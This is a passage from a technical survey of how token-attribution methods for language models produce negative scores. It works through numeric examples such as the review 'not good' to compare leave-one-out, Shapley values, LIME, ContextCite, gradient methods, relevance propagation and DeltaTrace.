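This reference is better founded than a borrowed filler, but it has limitations. Training included masks and real tokens, but integrated gradients also evaluates the model on blends of their embeddings, which never appeared in training. Because the target is a raw logit, a shift common to all logits still affects the scores. The approach also has to be part of training, so an existing model must be fine-tuned first, and Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees in that case.

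### Leaving the token unspecified

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, do without a substitute token. They keep the position but leave its value open, and compare the probability of the response given the full prompt with its probability given every prompt token except that one. The score is

A = ln [ P(response | prompt) / Σ w(v) · P(response | prompt with v in this position) ]

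The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The weight w(v) is the probability that v appears in this position given the rest of the prompt. A next-token model conditions only on earlier text, so it doesn't output this probability directly, and w(v) is computed with Bayes' rule instead. For each v, the probability of v given the earlier text is multiplied by the probability of the later text given v and the earlier text. Dividing this product by the sum of the products for all candidates gives w(v).

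Take "Rome" in "Anna moved from Rome to Paris and now speaks", and suppose that only three cities could stand there:

| Candidate | Weight | Probability of "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0.2 | 60% |
| Lyon | 0.3 | 85% |
| London | 0.5 | 70% |

The weighted average is 72.5%, so "Rome" scores ln(0.600 / 0.725) = −0.19 nats. A negative score means the response is less likely with this token than with the average plausible alternative.

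The average includes the real token, which limits how high a score can go. If the real token has 95% of the weight, the average can't fall below 95% of the response's actual probability, so the score can't exceed ln(1 / 0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats. A word that is predictable from the rest of the prompt will therefore never get a large positive score, even if the response depends on its meaning. Similarly, Shilpika and colleagues found that near-zero scores went mostly to tokens with few plausible replacements. A trained mask token has a similar limitation, since the model has learned to predict hidden words from their neighbours.

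In one of their examples, Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe. The prompt introduced the text with "Passage", whose second token, "age", had a negative score. The method's candidate replacements pointed to "Sentence", and with that word in the prompt the model wrote a more coherent answer. The replacement was useful, but it doesn't confirm the score, which concerned the probability of the original answer.

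The method has no settings to choose, and it usually did about as well as or better than five established methods on standard tests. The evidence comes from seven prompts and eight models, none above two billion parameters. The method also requires a lot of computation, because each prompt token requires a pass through the whole vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable candidates.

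### Stating the reference

Some recent papers describe their reference well enough for a reader to interpret the signs. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for words that make a model classify a text as a test or as real use. Its target is the difference between the logits of "Evaluation" and "Deployment", and its reference is a zero embedding. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a model's uncertainty about medical exam questions, uses real questions from the training data as references. It cuts or pads them to the prompt's length and keeps the prompt's attention mask and positions. Real questions are natural text, but this alignment compares each token with whatever is at the same position in another question.

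A published score should come with the target, what replaced the removed tokens, which tokens were left unchanged, and the target's score on both the prompt and the reference. For the prompt about Anna, two lines are enough: "Target: log-probability of 'French', −0.51 on the prompt and −3.22 on the reference. Reference: padding tokens in place of 'Anna', 'Rome' and 'Paris', with all other tokens and positions unchanged."

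## How methods that remove tokens produce negative scores

The most direct way to score a token is to remove it, run the model again and record how much the target score changes. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and fitted linear models all work this way. They differ in which other tokens stay in the input during each run and in how they combine the results. These differences alone can give the same token a positive score under one method and a negative score under another.

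Take the two-word review "not good". The target score is again the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". Suppose the model gives these values, with a filler in place of any missing word:

| Words present | Target score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

### Leave-one-out

A token's leave-one-out score is the target score on the full review minus the target score without that token. For "good" it is −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1, and for "not" it is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. The leave-one-out score is negative whenever the target score is higher without the token, so the −1 for "good" means that deleting "good" from this review would raise the target score by 1.

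Each score is the result of one experiment, which makes it easy to interpret. But the two scores sum to −4.5, while the whole review lowers the target score by only 1.5 compared with the reference. The totals differ because the words interact. Compared with the reference, the target score changes by +2 when "good" is present, −0.5 when "not" is present, and a further −3 when both are. Removing either word also removes the −3, so leave-one-out counts it in both scores: 2 − 3 = −1 for "good" and −0.5 − 3 = −3.5 for "not".

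### Shapley values

Shapley values split the −3 between the two words. The method starts from the reference, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the target score. It then averages each word's changes over all possible orders.

| Order | Change from "good" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | +2 | −3.5 |
| "not", then "good" | −1 | −0.5 |
| Average | +0.5 | −2 |

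The changes in each order sum to −1.5, and so do their averages. Each word gets half of the interaction, so the scores are 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.

The general formula, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply to machine learning models, is

φ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with the token) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of tokens, S runs over every subset of the other tokens, |S| is the size of that subset, and v is the target score when only the listed tokens are present. The factorial factor is the fraction of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before the one we are scoring. With two tokens, both fractions are 1/2.

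A token's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the target score changes when the token is added to each subset of the other tokens. The weights are all positive, so a negative value requires at least one subset where adding the token lowers the score. That subset doesn't have to resemble the real input. The leave-one-out difference gets a weight of only 1/d in a prompt of d tokens, which is 1% for 100 tokens. Every subset size gets the same total weight, so about half of the weight goes to inputs that are missing more than half of the other tokens.

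Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing up the target score that has three properties: the scores are additive, an input that is already absent scores zero, and a token's score never falls when a change to the model keeps or increases the token's effect in every subset. Their software, SHAP, estimates Shapley values and returns signed scores.

The *text plot* page in SHAP's documentation applies SHAP to DistilBERT, an older sentiment classifier, with the log-odds of a positive review as the target. In a review of the film *Life Stinks*, the word "Stinks" scores −2.17. Its presence lowered the target score on average, even though it is part of the title and expresses no opinion.

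### Why "good" can have either sign

The leave-one-out score of −1 measures what deleting "good" from this review would change. The Shapley value of +0.5 is the fair share of "good" in the total of −1.5, averaged over the ways of building up the review. Both are correct for the same model, input and reference. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that when two methods disagree, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which mathematical properties you prefer.

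Readers can easily misread either score as an answer to the other question. Someone who sees +0.5 and deletes "good" to make the review less positive will instead raise the target score by 1. Someone who sees −1 might conclude that the model treats "good" as unfavourable, although "good" on its own scores +2.

Leave-one-out is the better guide for editing a prompt, at least when making one edit at a time. Shapley values are better for dividing up a total, for example to report how much each of several documents contributed.

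### Fitted linear models

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes random sets of words from a text and records the model's output for each altered version. It then fits a linear formula that estimates the output as a constant plus a weight for each word present. These weights are the scores. A negative weight means that the output tended to be lower when the word was present, after accounting for the other words. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and "no fatigue" gets a negative weight because it counts against that diagnosis.

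For "not good", the best fit to all four inputs is 0.75 + 0.5 for "good" − 2 for "not". The word weights equal the Shapley values, although the two methods generally differ with three or more words. Because the formula has no term for the interaction between the words, it is off by 0.75 on each of the four scores.

LIME also gives more weight to altered texts that are close to the original, and this can change the sign. Suppose that a run's weight in the fit shrinks by the same factor for each word removed:

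| Factor per removed word | Weight of "good" | Weight of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all runs count equally) | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| 1/2 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| 1/4 | −0.4 | −2.9 |
| Close to 0 | −1.0 | −3.5 |

As the factor falls, the fit depends less on the run with neither word, and the weights approach the leave-one-out scores. The score for "good" can therefore be positive, zero or negative depending on a setting in the explanation software. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weighting makes the fit return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, forces the formula to match the model's output exactly on the full input and on the reference, and weights the remaining runs according to how many tokens are present.

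People use LIME weights to predict how removing words will change a classifier's output. The method's web page, *LIME*, describes a classifier that gives a text a 57% probability of being about atheism, with weights of 0.14 and 0.12 for the words "Host" and "NNTP". Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result matches. If a word's weight is negative, the same subtraction predicts that removing it will raise the probability.

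LIME scores only as many words as the user specifies in advance. It selects them with LASSO, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits the selected words again without the penalty. If a word has no score, LIME left it out, and its effect could have been positive or negative.

### ContextCite

ContextCite applies a similar fit to generated text. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, divide the documents in a prompt into sentences, and then:

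1. keep or delete each sentence at random, with a 50% chance of each
2. compute the probability that the model would write its original response with what is left
3. convert this probability to log-odds
4. repeat, usually 32 times, and fit a linear formula with LASSO

Each weight estimates how much a sentence raises or lowers the log-odds of the response. ContextCite doesn't restrict the weights to positive values, so its scores can be negative. A weight of −1 means that keeping the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 0.37. The paper's examples list only the four highest-scoring sentences or the eight highest-scoring words, so they show no negative scores. More recent work on scoring passages, such as *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), also allows any real number as a score.

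LASSO adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. At ContextCite's setting of 0.01, and with many balanced runs, this penalty moves each weight 0.04 towards zero, and any weight between −0.04 and +0.04 becomes exactly zero. In the "not good" example, +0.5 would become +0.46 and −2 would become −1.96.

The effect is much stronger with few runs. One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences and 32 runs. LASSO generally returns no more non-zero weights than there are runs, so at least 66 of the sentences must score exactly zero. A zero means that the fit accounts for those 32 runs without the sentence, which is weaker evidence than a measured effect of zero, so a sentence with a small negative effect can easily score zero.

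Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the penalty because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. In that case, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. On the 2024 models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, their 32-run fits found influential sentences about as well as, or better than, leave-one-out, attention weights and gradient norms.

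### How many runs, and how much noise

These are the numbers of model runs required to score a context of 100 sentences:

| Method | Model runs | What can distort a small score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | No sampling involved |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | No sampling involved |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 9,900 | Which orders came up |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 | Which samples came up, and which sentences LIME selected |
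| ContextCite | 32 | Which samples came up, and the LASSO penalty |

Exact Shapley values are practical only for short inputs. Computing them for the eight tokens of "Is this the Krusty Krab?" takes 2⁸ = 256 runs, in line with Mindful Modeler's estimate of at least a couple of hundred. ContextCite can reuse its 32 runs for every sentence of the response, because each run gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens.

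Sampling can produce the wrong sign. In the "not good" example, a random order gives "good" either +2 or −1, with equal probability. The average over ten random orders is negative whenever "good" comes first in three or fewer of them, which happens 17% of the time although the true value is +0.5. With 100 orders, the chance is below 0.1%. Checking that the scores sum to −1.5 doesn't detect this error, because the changes in every order sum to −1.5. Using each order together with its reverse greatly reduces this error, and with two words, one such pair gives the exact answer.

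Tests of sampled Shapley values against exact ones usually report good agreement, but they measure it over all the scores at once:

- *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scored 20 actions in simulations with language model agents. With 1,000 samples, the cosine similarity between estimated and exact scores was typically above 0.99.
- *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which explains robot control policies, found in a simulated test that the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89 with 128 random orders, and that it rose with more orders.

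Estimated scores can have a high cosine similarity to the exact scores even if some small scores have the wrong sign. For example, if the exact scores are 3 and 0.1 and the estimates are 3 and −0.1, the cosine similarity is 0.998.

Fitted weights are noisy too, partly because whatever a linear formula can't represent acts like random error. In the "not good" example, each prediction is off by 0.75, so with 32 random runs the standard error of each weight is about 0.27. A word with no effect could easily get a score of −0.2. An easy precaution is to compute the scores several times with new random draws and ignore the sign of any score whose sign changes.

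Scores can also be noisy when the model generates a new response for each altered prompt, because the same prompt can give different results. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two remedies. Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it guarantees additivity, but it can make the model seem less random than it is. Averaging several results per subset gives steadier scores, but they no longer add up exactly. Measuring the log-probability of a fixed response avoids this noise.

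### Scoring phrases and sentences

Removing several tokens together reduces the number of runs and can resolve the conflict over "good". If "not good" is treated as one unit, every method above gives it a score of −1.5 (before any LASSO penalty), because the only comparison left is between the full review and the reference.

Scoring tokens as a group also hides whether each token's own effect is positive or negative. SHAP's text plot shows a film review containing "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either." The software scored these 13 tokens as one unit, at +0.98. Dividing that score equally among them gives "crap" +0.08, but this shouldn't count as evidence about the word, because the software never measured the effect of removing "crap" alone.

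Merging units can also change Shapley values. Suppose the target score rises from 0 to 1 only when three words are all present. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so two of them together have 2/3. If those two words are merged into one unit, that unit and the third word each get 1/2.

Sentences are usually safer units than words, because a linear formula fits them better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because words depend on each other more strongly. But sentences can depend on each other too, as in their example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John, so that sentence's score includes the effect of changing what the last sentence means.

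Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine coarse and fine units in MExGen, a tool for explaining summaries and answers. It scores sentences first, then divides the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. It offers three scoring methods, all of which can return negative values:

- **Leave-one-out** deletes one unit at a time.
- **C-LIME** is a linear fit that deletes at most two or three units at a time and uses 5 to 10 runs per unit. In the experiments it had no sparsity penalty, so small weights didn't become exact zeros.
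- **L-SHAP** approximates Shapley values by varying only the neighbours of the unit, up to one or two positions away.

Limits on which words can be removed together affect the sign of a score. In a 20-word review, only one of the 190 possible word pairs is "not" and "good". C-LIME with a limit of two would therefore nearly always keep "not" when it removes "good", and "good" would score close to −1. L-SHAP's score depends on how many neighbours it varies. If "not good" is in the middle of the review and the other words have no effect, "good" scores +0.5 with one neighbour on each side. With two on each side, and at most two of them removed at once, it scores −0.25, because more of the runs keep "not". In "not, to my mind, good", "not" and "good" are four positions apart, so L-SHAP with these settings would never remove "not" while scoring "good". If the words in between have no effect, "good"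 would score −1.

When a model returns only text, MExGen compares each new response with the original, so leave-one-out scores are normally zero or positive. Scores that average over several removals can still be negative. Suppose there are two passages, A and B, and the similarity is 1 with both, 0.9 without B, 0.4 without A and 0.6 without either. Adding B raises the similarity by 0.1 when A is present and lowers it by 0.2 when A is absent, so B's Shapley value is −0.05.

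Negative scores in MExGen have less detail than positive ones, because the tool automatically divides only the highest-scoring sentences. If three sentences score +2, +0.5 and −1, it divides the first. A user who wants to know which phrase of the third sentence worked against the response has to select that sentence by hand. In the published tests, units are deleted from the highest score downwards until 20% of the tokens are gone. Leave-one-out did nearly as well as the other two methods, but these tests evaluate the strongest positive scores and don't measure how accurate the negative ones are.

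### Predicting removal effects without removing anything

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes AT2, a small predictor trained to estimate the effects of removing tokens, so that new prompts require no removals. A language model has many *attention heads*, components that each assign weights to earlier tokens when the model processes a new one. To score a token, AT2 multiplies the weight from each head by a learned coefficient for that head and adds up the results.

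AT2 learns its coefficients from 2,000 examples, removing random sets of tokens from each one 32 times, which takes about 64,000 model runs. It adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original text. After training, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single model run. On three small models, AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a new linear formula to each example using many removals.

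AT2's scores can be negative because its coefficients can be, but the size of a score has no unit. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves a correlation unchanged, so +0.5 and −2 fit the training data as well as +5 and −20. The signs matter because reversing all of them would reverse the correlation. An AT2 score of −2 therefore predicts that the token makes the response less likely, but it doesn't mean a loss of 2 nats.

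The signs are probably less reliable than those from actual removals. Attention weights are never negative, so a token can get a negative score only through heads with negative coefficients. Each head has the same coefficient for every prompt. If a head attends equally to "good" in "good" and in "not good", it adds the same amount to the score of "good" both times, although removing the word lowers the target score in one case and raises it in the other. The paper's visualisations highlight only tokens that score above 20% of the maximum, so readers can find negative scores only in the raw numbers.

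## How methods that look inside the model produce negative scores

A language model turns token embeddings into an output through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. Another family of methods traces the target score back through that chain. These methods typically need one or two runs of the model and one backward pass, regardless of prompt length, whereas leave-one-out needs a run for every token. But they need a rule at each step for dividing a result among the numbers that produced it, and the choice of rule affects the signs of the scores.

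### Gradients

The *gradient* of the target score at a token's embedding is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding. Take the review "not good" again, where the target score is 0 with neither word, 2 with "good" alone, −0.5 with "not" alone and −1.5 with both. Suppose that embeddings have only two entries and that the filler is an embedding of zeros:

| Word | Embedding | Slopes | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
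|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | 2.24 | −1 |
| "not" | (1, 2) | (−0.5, −1.5) | 1.58 | −3.5 |

*Gradient norm* is unsigned because it is the length of the list of slopes, √(1 + 4) = 2.24 for "good". It measures how fast the target score changes when the embedding moves a small distance in the most effective direction. The norm doesn't include the embedding's own values, and here it ranks "good" above "not", the reverse of gradient × input.

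*Gradient × input* can be positive or negative because it measures the rate at which the target score changes in one particular direction, as the token's whole embedding is scaled up. For "good" it is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so scaling up the embedding slightly lowers the target score.

The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial *Salience Maps for Text* compares signed scores with gradient norms on a small sentiment classifier. Replacing "tedious" with "exciting" in "a sometimes tedious film" changed the predicted label from negative to positive. The signed scores changed a lot, while the gradient norms hardly changed.

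Scores with the same method name can be signed or unsigned. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2025) adds the absolute values of each token's entries in gradient × input and integrated gradients. If a token's two entries are 3 and −4, the usual sum is −1, while the sum of absolute values is 7.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slopes while all the embeddings move together from the reference to their real values, then multiplies each average by the distance travelled. To follow this for "not good", let a word's position be 0 at the filler, 1 at its real embedding, and in between for a blend of the two:

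| Position of both words | Slope for "good" | Slope for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.5 |
| Average over the path | +0.5 | −2 |

The distance is 1 for each word, so each word's score equals its average slope. The slope for "good" is positive for the first two thirds of the path and negative after that, but the positive part outweighs the negative part, so the score is positive.

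Software samples the path at a limited number of points, which can affect a score like this one. The formula in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) uses the slope at the end of each step. With 20 steps, the paper's setting, "good" would score +0.43, compared with +0.20 with five steps and −0.25 with two.

### Why the scores match leave-one-out and Shapley values here

Gradient × input gives the leave-one-out scores, −1 for "good" and −3.5 for "not", while integrated gradients gives the Shapley values, +0.5 and −2. Both results follow from the formula for the target score, 2g − 0.5n − 3gn, where g and n are the positions of "good" and "not" between 0 (removed) and 1 (fully present). The score changes linearly when one word moves and the other stays fixed, so the slope for "good" at the full review equals the whole change from removing it.

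For integrated gradients, the slope for "good" at position 0.3 is the average effect of adding "good" if "not" were present 30% of the time. Averaging over all positions gives the same weights as averaging over all orders of adding the tokens. This holds for any number of tokens, as long as the target score is linear in each one.

Real networks bend. Suppose a second model computes 2g⁵ − 0.5n − 3g³n. It gives the same four target scores as the first model, because raising 0 or 1 to a power changes nothing, so no removal experiment can tell the two apart. The gradient methods can:

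| Method | First model: "good", "not" | Second model: "good", "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1, −3.5 | −1, −3.5 |
| Gradient × input | −1, −3.5 | +1, −3.5 |
| Shapley values | +0.5, −2 | +0.5, −2 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.5, −2 | −0.25, −1.25 |

The score for "good" has changed sign under both gradient methods because the model now responds differently to blends of a word and a filler, which users never type.

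This match does not hold in trained networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older model, using two sets of film reviews. The correlation between integrated gradients and leave-one-out was −0.05 on one set and 0.00 on the other. Some gap is expected because integrated gradients is closer in principle to Shapley values than to leave-one-out. The researchers also scaled each text's scores to sum to one, which would reverse every sign wherever the sum was negative and may explain part of the result.

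Disagreements about sign are also easy to find in single examples. In the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, a classifier labels a review of an actress's performance as negative. Integrated gradients gives "actress" and "her" clearly positive scores for that label, while LIME gives them small negative ones. Changing the words to "actor" and "his" leaves the prediction and its confidence almost unchanged, so neither sign is much help in predicting the effect of the edit.

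### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the target score at the output and passes it back one layer at a time. The amount each unit of the network receives is its *relevance*. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to its value.

Suppose two inputs contribute +5 and −3 to a unit, giving it a value of 2, and the unit's relevance is also 2. The inputs then receive relevance scores of +5 and −3. If the unit instead lowers the output and has a relevance of −2, the inputs receive −5 and +3. A token can therefore get negative relevance by increasing a unit that lowers the target score or by decreasing one that raises it.

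Other rules treat the positive and negative parts differently. The γ-rule adds extra weight, set by the number γ, to contributions with the same sign as the unit's value. For the unit above, with a relevance of 2:

| γ | Input contributing +5 | Input contributing −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic rule) | +5.00 | −3.00 |
| 0.25 | +3.85 | −1.85 |
| 1 | +2.86 | −0.86 |
| Very large (the z⁺-rule) | +2.00 | 0.00 |

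Every row sums to 2, so you can't tell from the total which rule the software used. If the z⁺-rule applies throughout the network and the target score is positive, no token can get a negative score.

Achtibat and colleagues use the γ-rule only for image models, where it reduces noise. They saw no noise in language models and kept a version of the basic rule there, so negative relevance remains. According to their survey of earlier variants, Voita and colleagues (2021) used the z⁺-rule in attention layers. Chefer and colleagues (2021) kept only positive values at a similar step, so their method can't show evidence against an output.

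Relevance propagation also differs from gradient × input at curved functions. SiLU, a function that many language models apply to their internal values, turns −2 into −0.24. Its slope at −2 is −0.09, so gradient × input gives the unit's input a contribution of −2 × −0.09 = +0.18. The relevance rule instead passes the −0.24 through unchanged, so the two methods give the same unit opposite signs.

Gradient × input and relevance propagation also differ in how they handle normalisation layers. These layers divide a list of numbers by its overall size, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). Because scaling the list up doesn't change the result, gradient × input passes back almost no score in total. Relevance propagation avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant.

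Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured how much these changes help. They replaced internal values in GPT-2 Large with those from a second prompt and recorded the effect on a logit difference. For the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, estimates from plain slopes had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, compared with 0.956 for estimates from relevance propagation. These scores are for internal parts of an old model, but they suggest that slopes at a single point poorly predict the effect of a large change.

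A unit's value often includes a constant, called a *bias*, that comes from no input. Suppose the inputs contribute +0.5 and −1 and the bias contributes 1.5, so the unit's value and relevance are both 1. Sharing the relevance in proportion to these contributions gives the inputs +0.5 and −1 and the bias 1.5. If the software leaves out the bias so that the input scores add up to 1, it divides by the inputs' sum, −0.5, instead of 1. The inputs then get −1 and +2, and both signs are wrong. Achtibat and colleagues warn of such sign flips and assign the bias its share of the relevance.

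Relevance scores therefore add up to the target score only if all biases are zero, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out. Higgs and colleagues describe relevance propagation as having an implicit baseline. Because no stated reference is subtracted from the target score, the scores for a raw logit include its arbitrary offset.

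### Attention and the problem of products

An attention head multiplies the weight it gives each earlier token by a *value*, a list of numbers computed from that token's representation, and adds up the products. Both factors depend on the prompt, so a method has to decide how to divide their product. If the weight is 0.6 and the value is a single number, −1, the product is −0.6:

| Method | Share of the weight | Share of the value | Total |
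|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| AttnLRP | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| CP-LRP | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Gradient × input counts the product of attention weight and value twice. CP-LRP, an earlier variant by Ali and colleagues (2022), treats attention weights as constants, so a token that matters only because it changes those weights gets no score. AttnLRP passes half of the relevance back through the weight to the representations that determined it. Softmax absorbs some of this relevance because it returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, a default that Achtibat and colleagues treat as a kind of bias.

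A side effect of the equal split is that scores depend on the order in which the network multiplies. You et al. use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the factors 2, 3 and 4 score 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they score 12, 6 and 6. Each factor's leave-one-out score is 24 in both cases.

This can reverse a score's sign. If the first factor also lowers the output by 9 through a separate path, its score is 6 − 9 = −3 in one version and 12 − 9 = +3 in the other, although both networks compute the same function.

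Tests have given different results on whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP is better. On BERT, You and colleagues found that CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out on short reviews, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on longer reviews both had a correlation of about 0.26. Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from Llama 2 prompts in order of their scores and found that AttnLRP did clearly better.

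Arras and colleagues checked the signs of scores explaining the difference between the logits of a singular and a plural verb. They expected a positive score for the verb's subject and a zero or negative score for every other token. Random scores matched this expectation for 50% of tokens, gradient × input for 50% to 61%, and relevance propagation for only 23% to 45%, although relevance propagation was much better at ranking the subject near the top. The researchers concluded that the expectation was wrong. Many tokens other than the subject get positive relevance, so a positive score doesn't identify the word that decides the answer.

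### Counting logits: ALTI-Logit

A model builds its final list of numbers by adding to it at each layer. Ferrando and colleagues multiply each addition by a candidate's output list to measure how much it raises or lowers the candidate's logit. The part that attention adds is itself a sum over earlier positions, so each position gets a signed score in logits at each layer.

By the middle layers, the representation at a position contains information from several tokens, and ALTI-Logit estimates each token's share. In the paper's example, the representations at two positions add 10 and 4 logits to the prediction "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first and a quarter of the second, so it scores 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = +6. If the second representation had subtracted 24 logits instead, "upon" would have scored 5 − 6 = −1.

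ALTI-Logit's shares are proportions and have no sign. The sign comes only from the final step, where a mixed representation raises or lowers the logit. Suppose the representation at "good" is 70% "good" and 30% "not", and it lowers the logit of "Positive" by 2. "Good" then gets −1.4 and "not" gets −0.6. "Not" may have turned a favourable word into an unfavourable one, but ALTI-Logit can't record that kind of reversal.

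It also does not assign the feed-forward blocks' contributions to any token, so the token scores add up to the logit only when those contributions and any biases are included. For example, if the token scores total +6, the blocks contribute −4 and there are no biases, the logit is 2.

### DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, compares two runs of the model on the same response, one with the real prompt and one with end-of-text tokens in place of the explained tokens. It divides the difference in log-probability among those tokens as follows:

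1. Record all internal values in both runs.
2. Go backwards through the network, using these values to compute a slope for each input of each operation.
3. Multiply the slopes that arrive at each token's embedding by the change in that embedding between the two runs, and add the products.

The slopes in step 2 are *secants*. A secant is the slope of the straight line between two points on a curve, while an ordinary gradient is the slope at one point. For example, if the input of a SiLU unit is 1 in the masked run and −2 in the original run, its output goes from 0.73 to −0.24, a change of −0.97. The secant is −0.97 / −3 = +0.32, and multiplying it by the input's change of −3 gives the exact change in output. The gradient at −2 is −0.09, and using it instead would give a rise of 0.27. When the input is the same in both runs, DeltaTrace uses the ordinary gradient.

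**Products.** In attention, the weight and the value can both change between the runs. Suppose the weight goes from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and the value from 1 to −1. The output goes from 0.2 to −0.6, a change of −0.8. How much of this belongs to each factor depends on which one changes first:

| Order | Due to the weight | Due to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight first | 0.4 × 1 = +0.4 | 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 |
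| Value first | 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4 | 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 |
| Average | 0 | −0.8 |

DeltaTrace takes the average. It computes the change in the output as the average weight times the change in value, plus the average value times the change in weight: 0.4 × (−2) + 0 × 0.4 = −0.8. This splits the interaction term, 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, equally between the two factors. The entire change is attributed to the value and none to the weight. The weight's score of zero is the average of +0.4 and −0.4, so it doesn't mean that the shift in attention had no effect.

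DeltaTrace also has an exact rule for softmax, where the candidates compete for probability. In the earlier example, an added token raised A's logit from 2 to 3 and B's from 2 to 5, which changed A's log-probability by −1.43. For each candidate, the rule divides the change in probability by the change in log-probability, giving 0.27 for A and 0.67 for B, or 28% and 72% of their sum.

The slope for A's own logit is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and the slope for B's is −0.72. A's rise of 1 contributes +0.72 and B's rise of 3 contributes −2.15, for a total of −1.43. The added token's score is negative because the token raised B's logit more than A's.

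The scores add up to the whole difference in log-probability because, for each operation, the change in the output equals the sum of each input's change times that input's slope. The secant, product and softmax rules all satisfy this exactly. Each step backward from the output replaces a value's change with the changes of the values that produced it, each multiplied by its slope, so the total stays the same.

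The method repeats this step for those values, and so on. If a value feeds several later operations, the method adds up the slopes that come back from them. The computation has no loops, so the process ends at the input embeddings. Tokens that are the same in both runs have a change of zero, so the scores of the explained tokens must sum to the whole difference.

DeltaTrace measures the total but splits it by convention. With a reference of zero, it divides the product of 2, 3 and 4 into 6, 6 and 12 or into 12, 6 and 6, depending on the order of multiplication, as AttnLRP does. The Shapley values are 8 each. For both models of "not good", DeltaTrace returns the Shapley values, +0.5 for "good" and −2 for "not", because the secants of g³ and g⁵ between 0 and 1 all have slope 1. The +0.5 doesn't predict the effect of deleting "good".

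The method also covers models that replace some attention layers with a recurrent memory, again by averaging two orders of change. It did better than older methods on most of the paper's tests. Scoring 16 examples with Qwen3-8B took 11.4 seconds in total.

### Attention weights and other scores without a sign

Attention weights come out of a softmax, so they are never negative and sum to 1 at each position. In the example above, the token with a weight of 0.6 had a value of −1, so the model attended to it strongly and it lowered the output. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) and *Jacobian Scopes* both caution that these weights may not reflect a token's actual effect on the output.

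A high attention weight doesn't show that a token supports the output, and the absence of negative weights doesn't show that no token opposed it. Attention weights can't explain why the model chose one word over another. In the prompt about Anna, the weights at the last position are the same whether the word being explained is "French" or "Italian". The weights also aren't shares of the target score, since softmax makes them sum to 1 for every output.

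*Attention rollout* multiplies the attention weights of all the layers together, with an allowance for information that skips a layer. The weights are positive, so their products are too, and the resulting scores are still unsigned. Achtibat and colleagues tested rollout on next-word prediction by removing tokens from Llama 2 prompts in order of their scores. It got −3.49, much worse than the −0.07 for random scores (higher is better).

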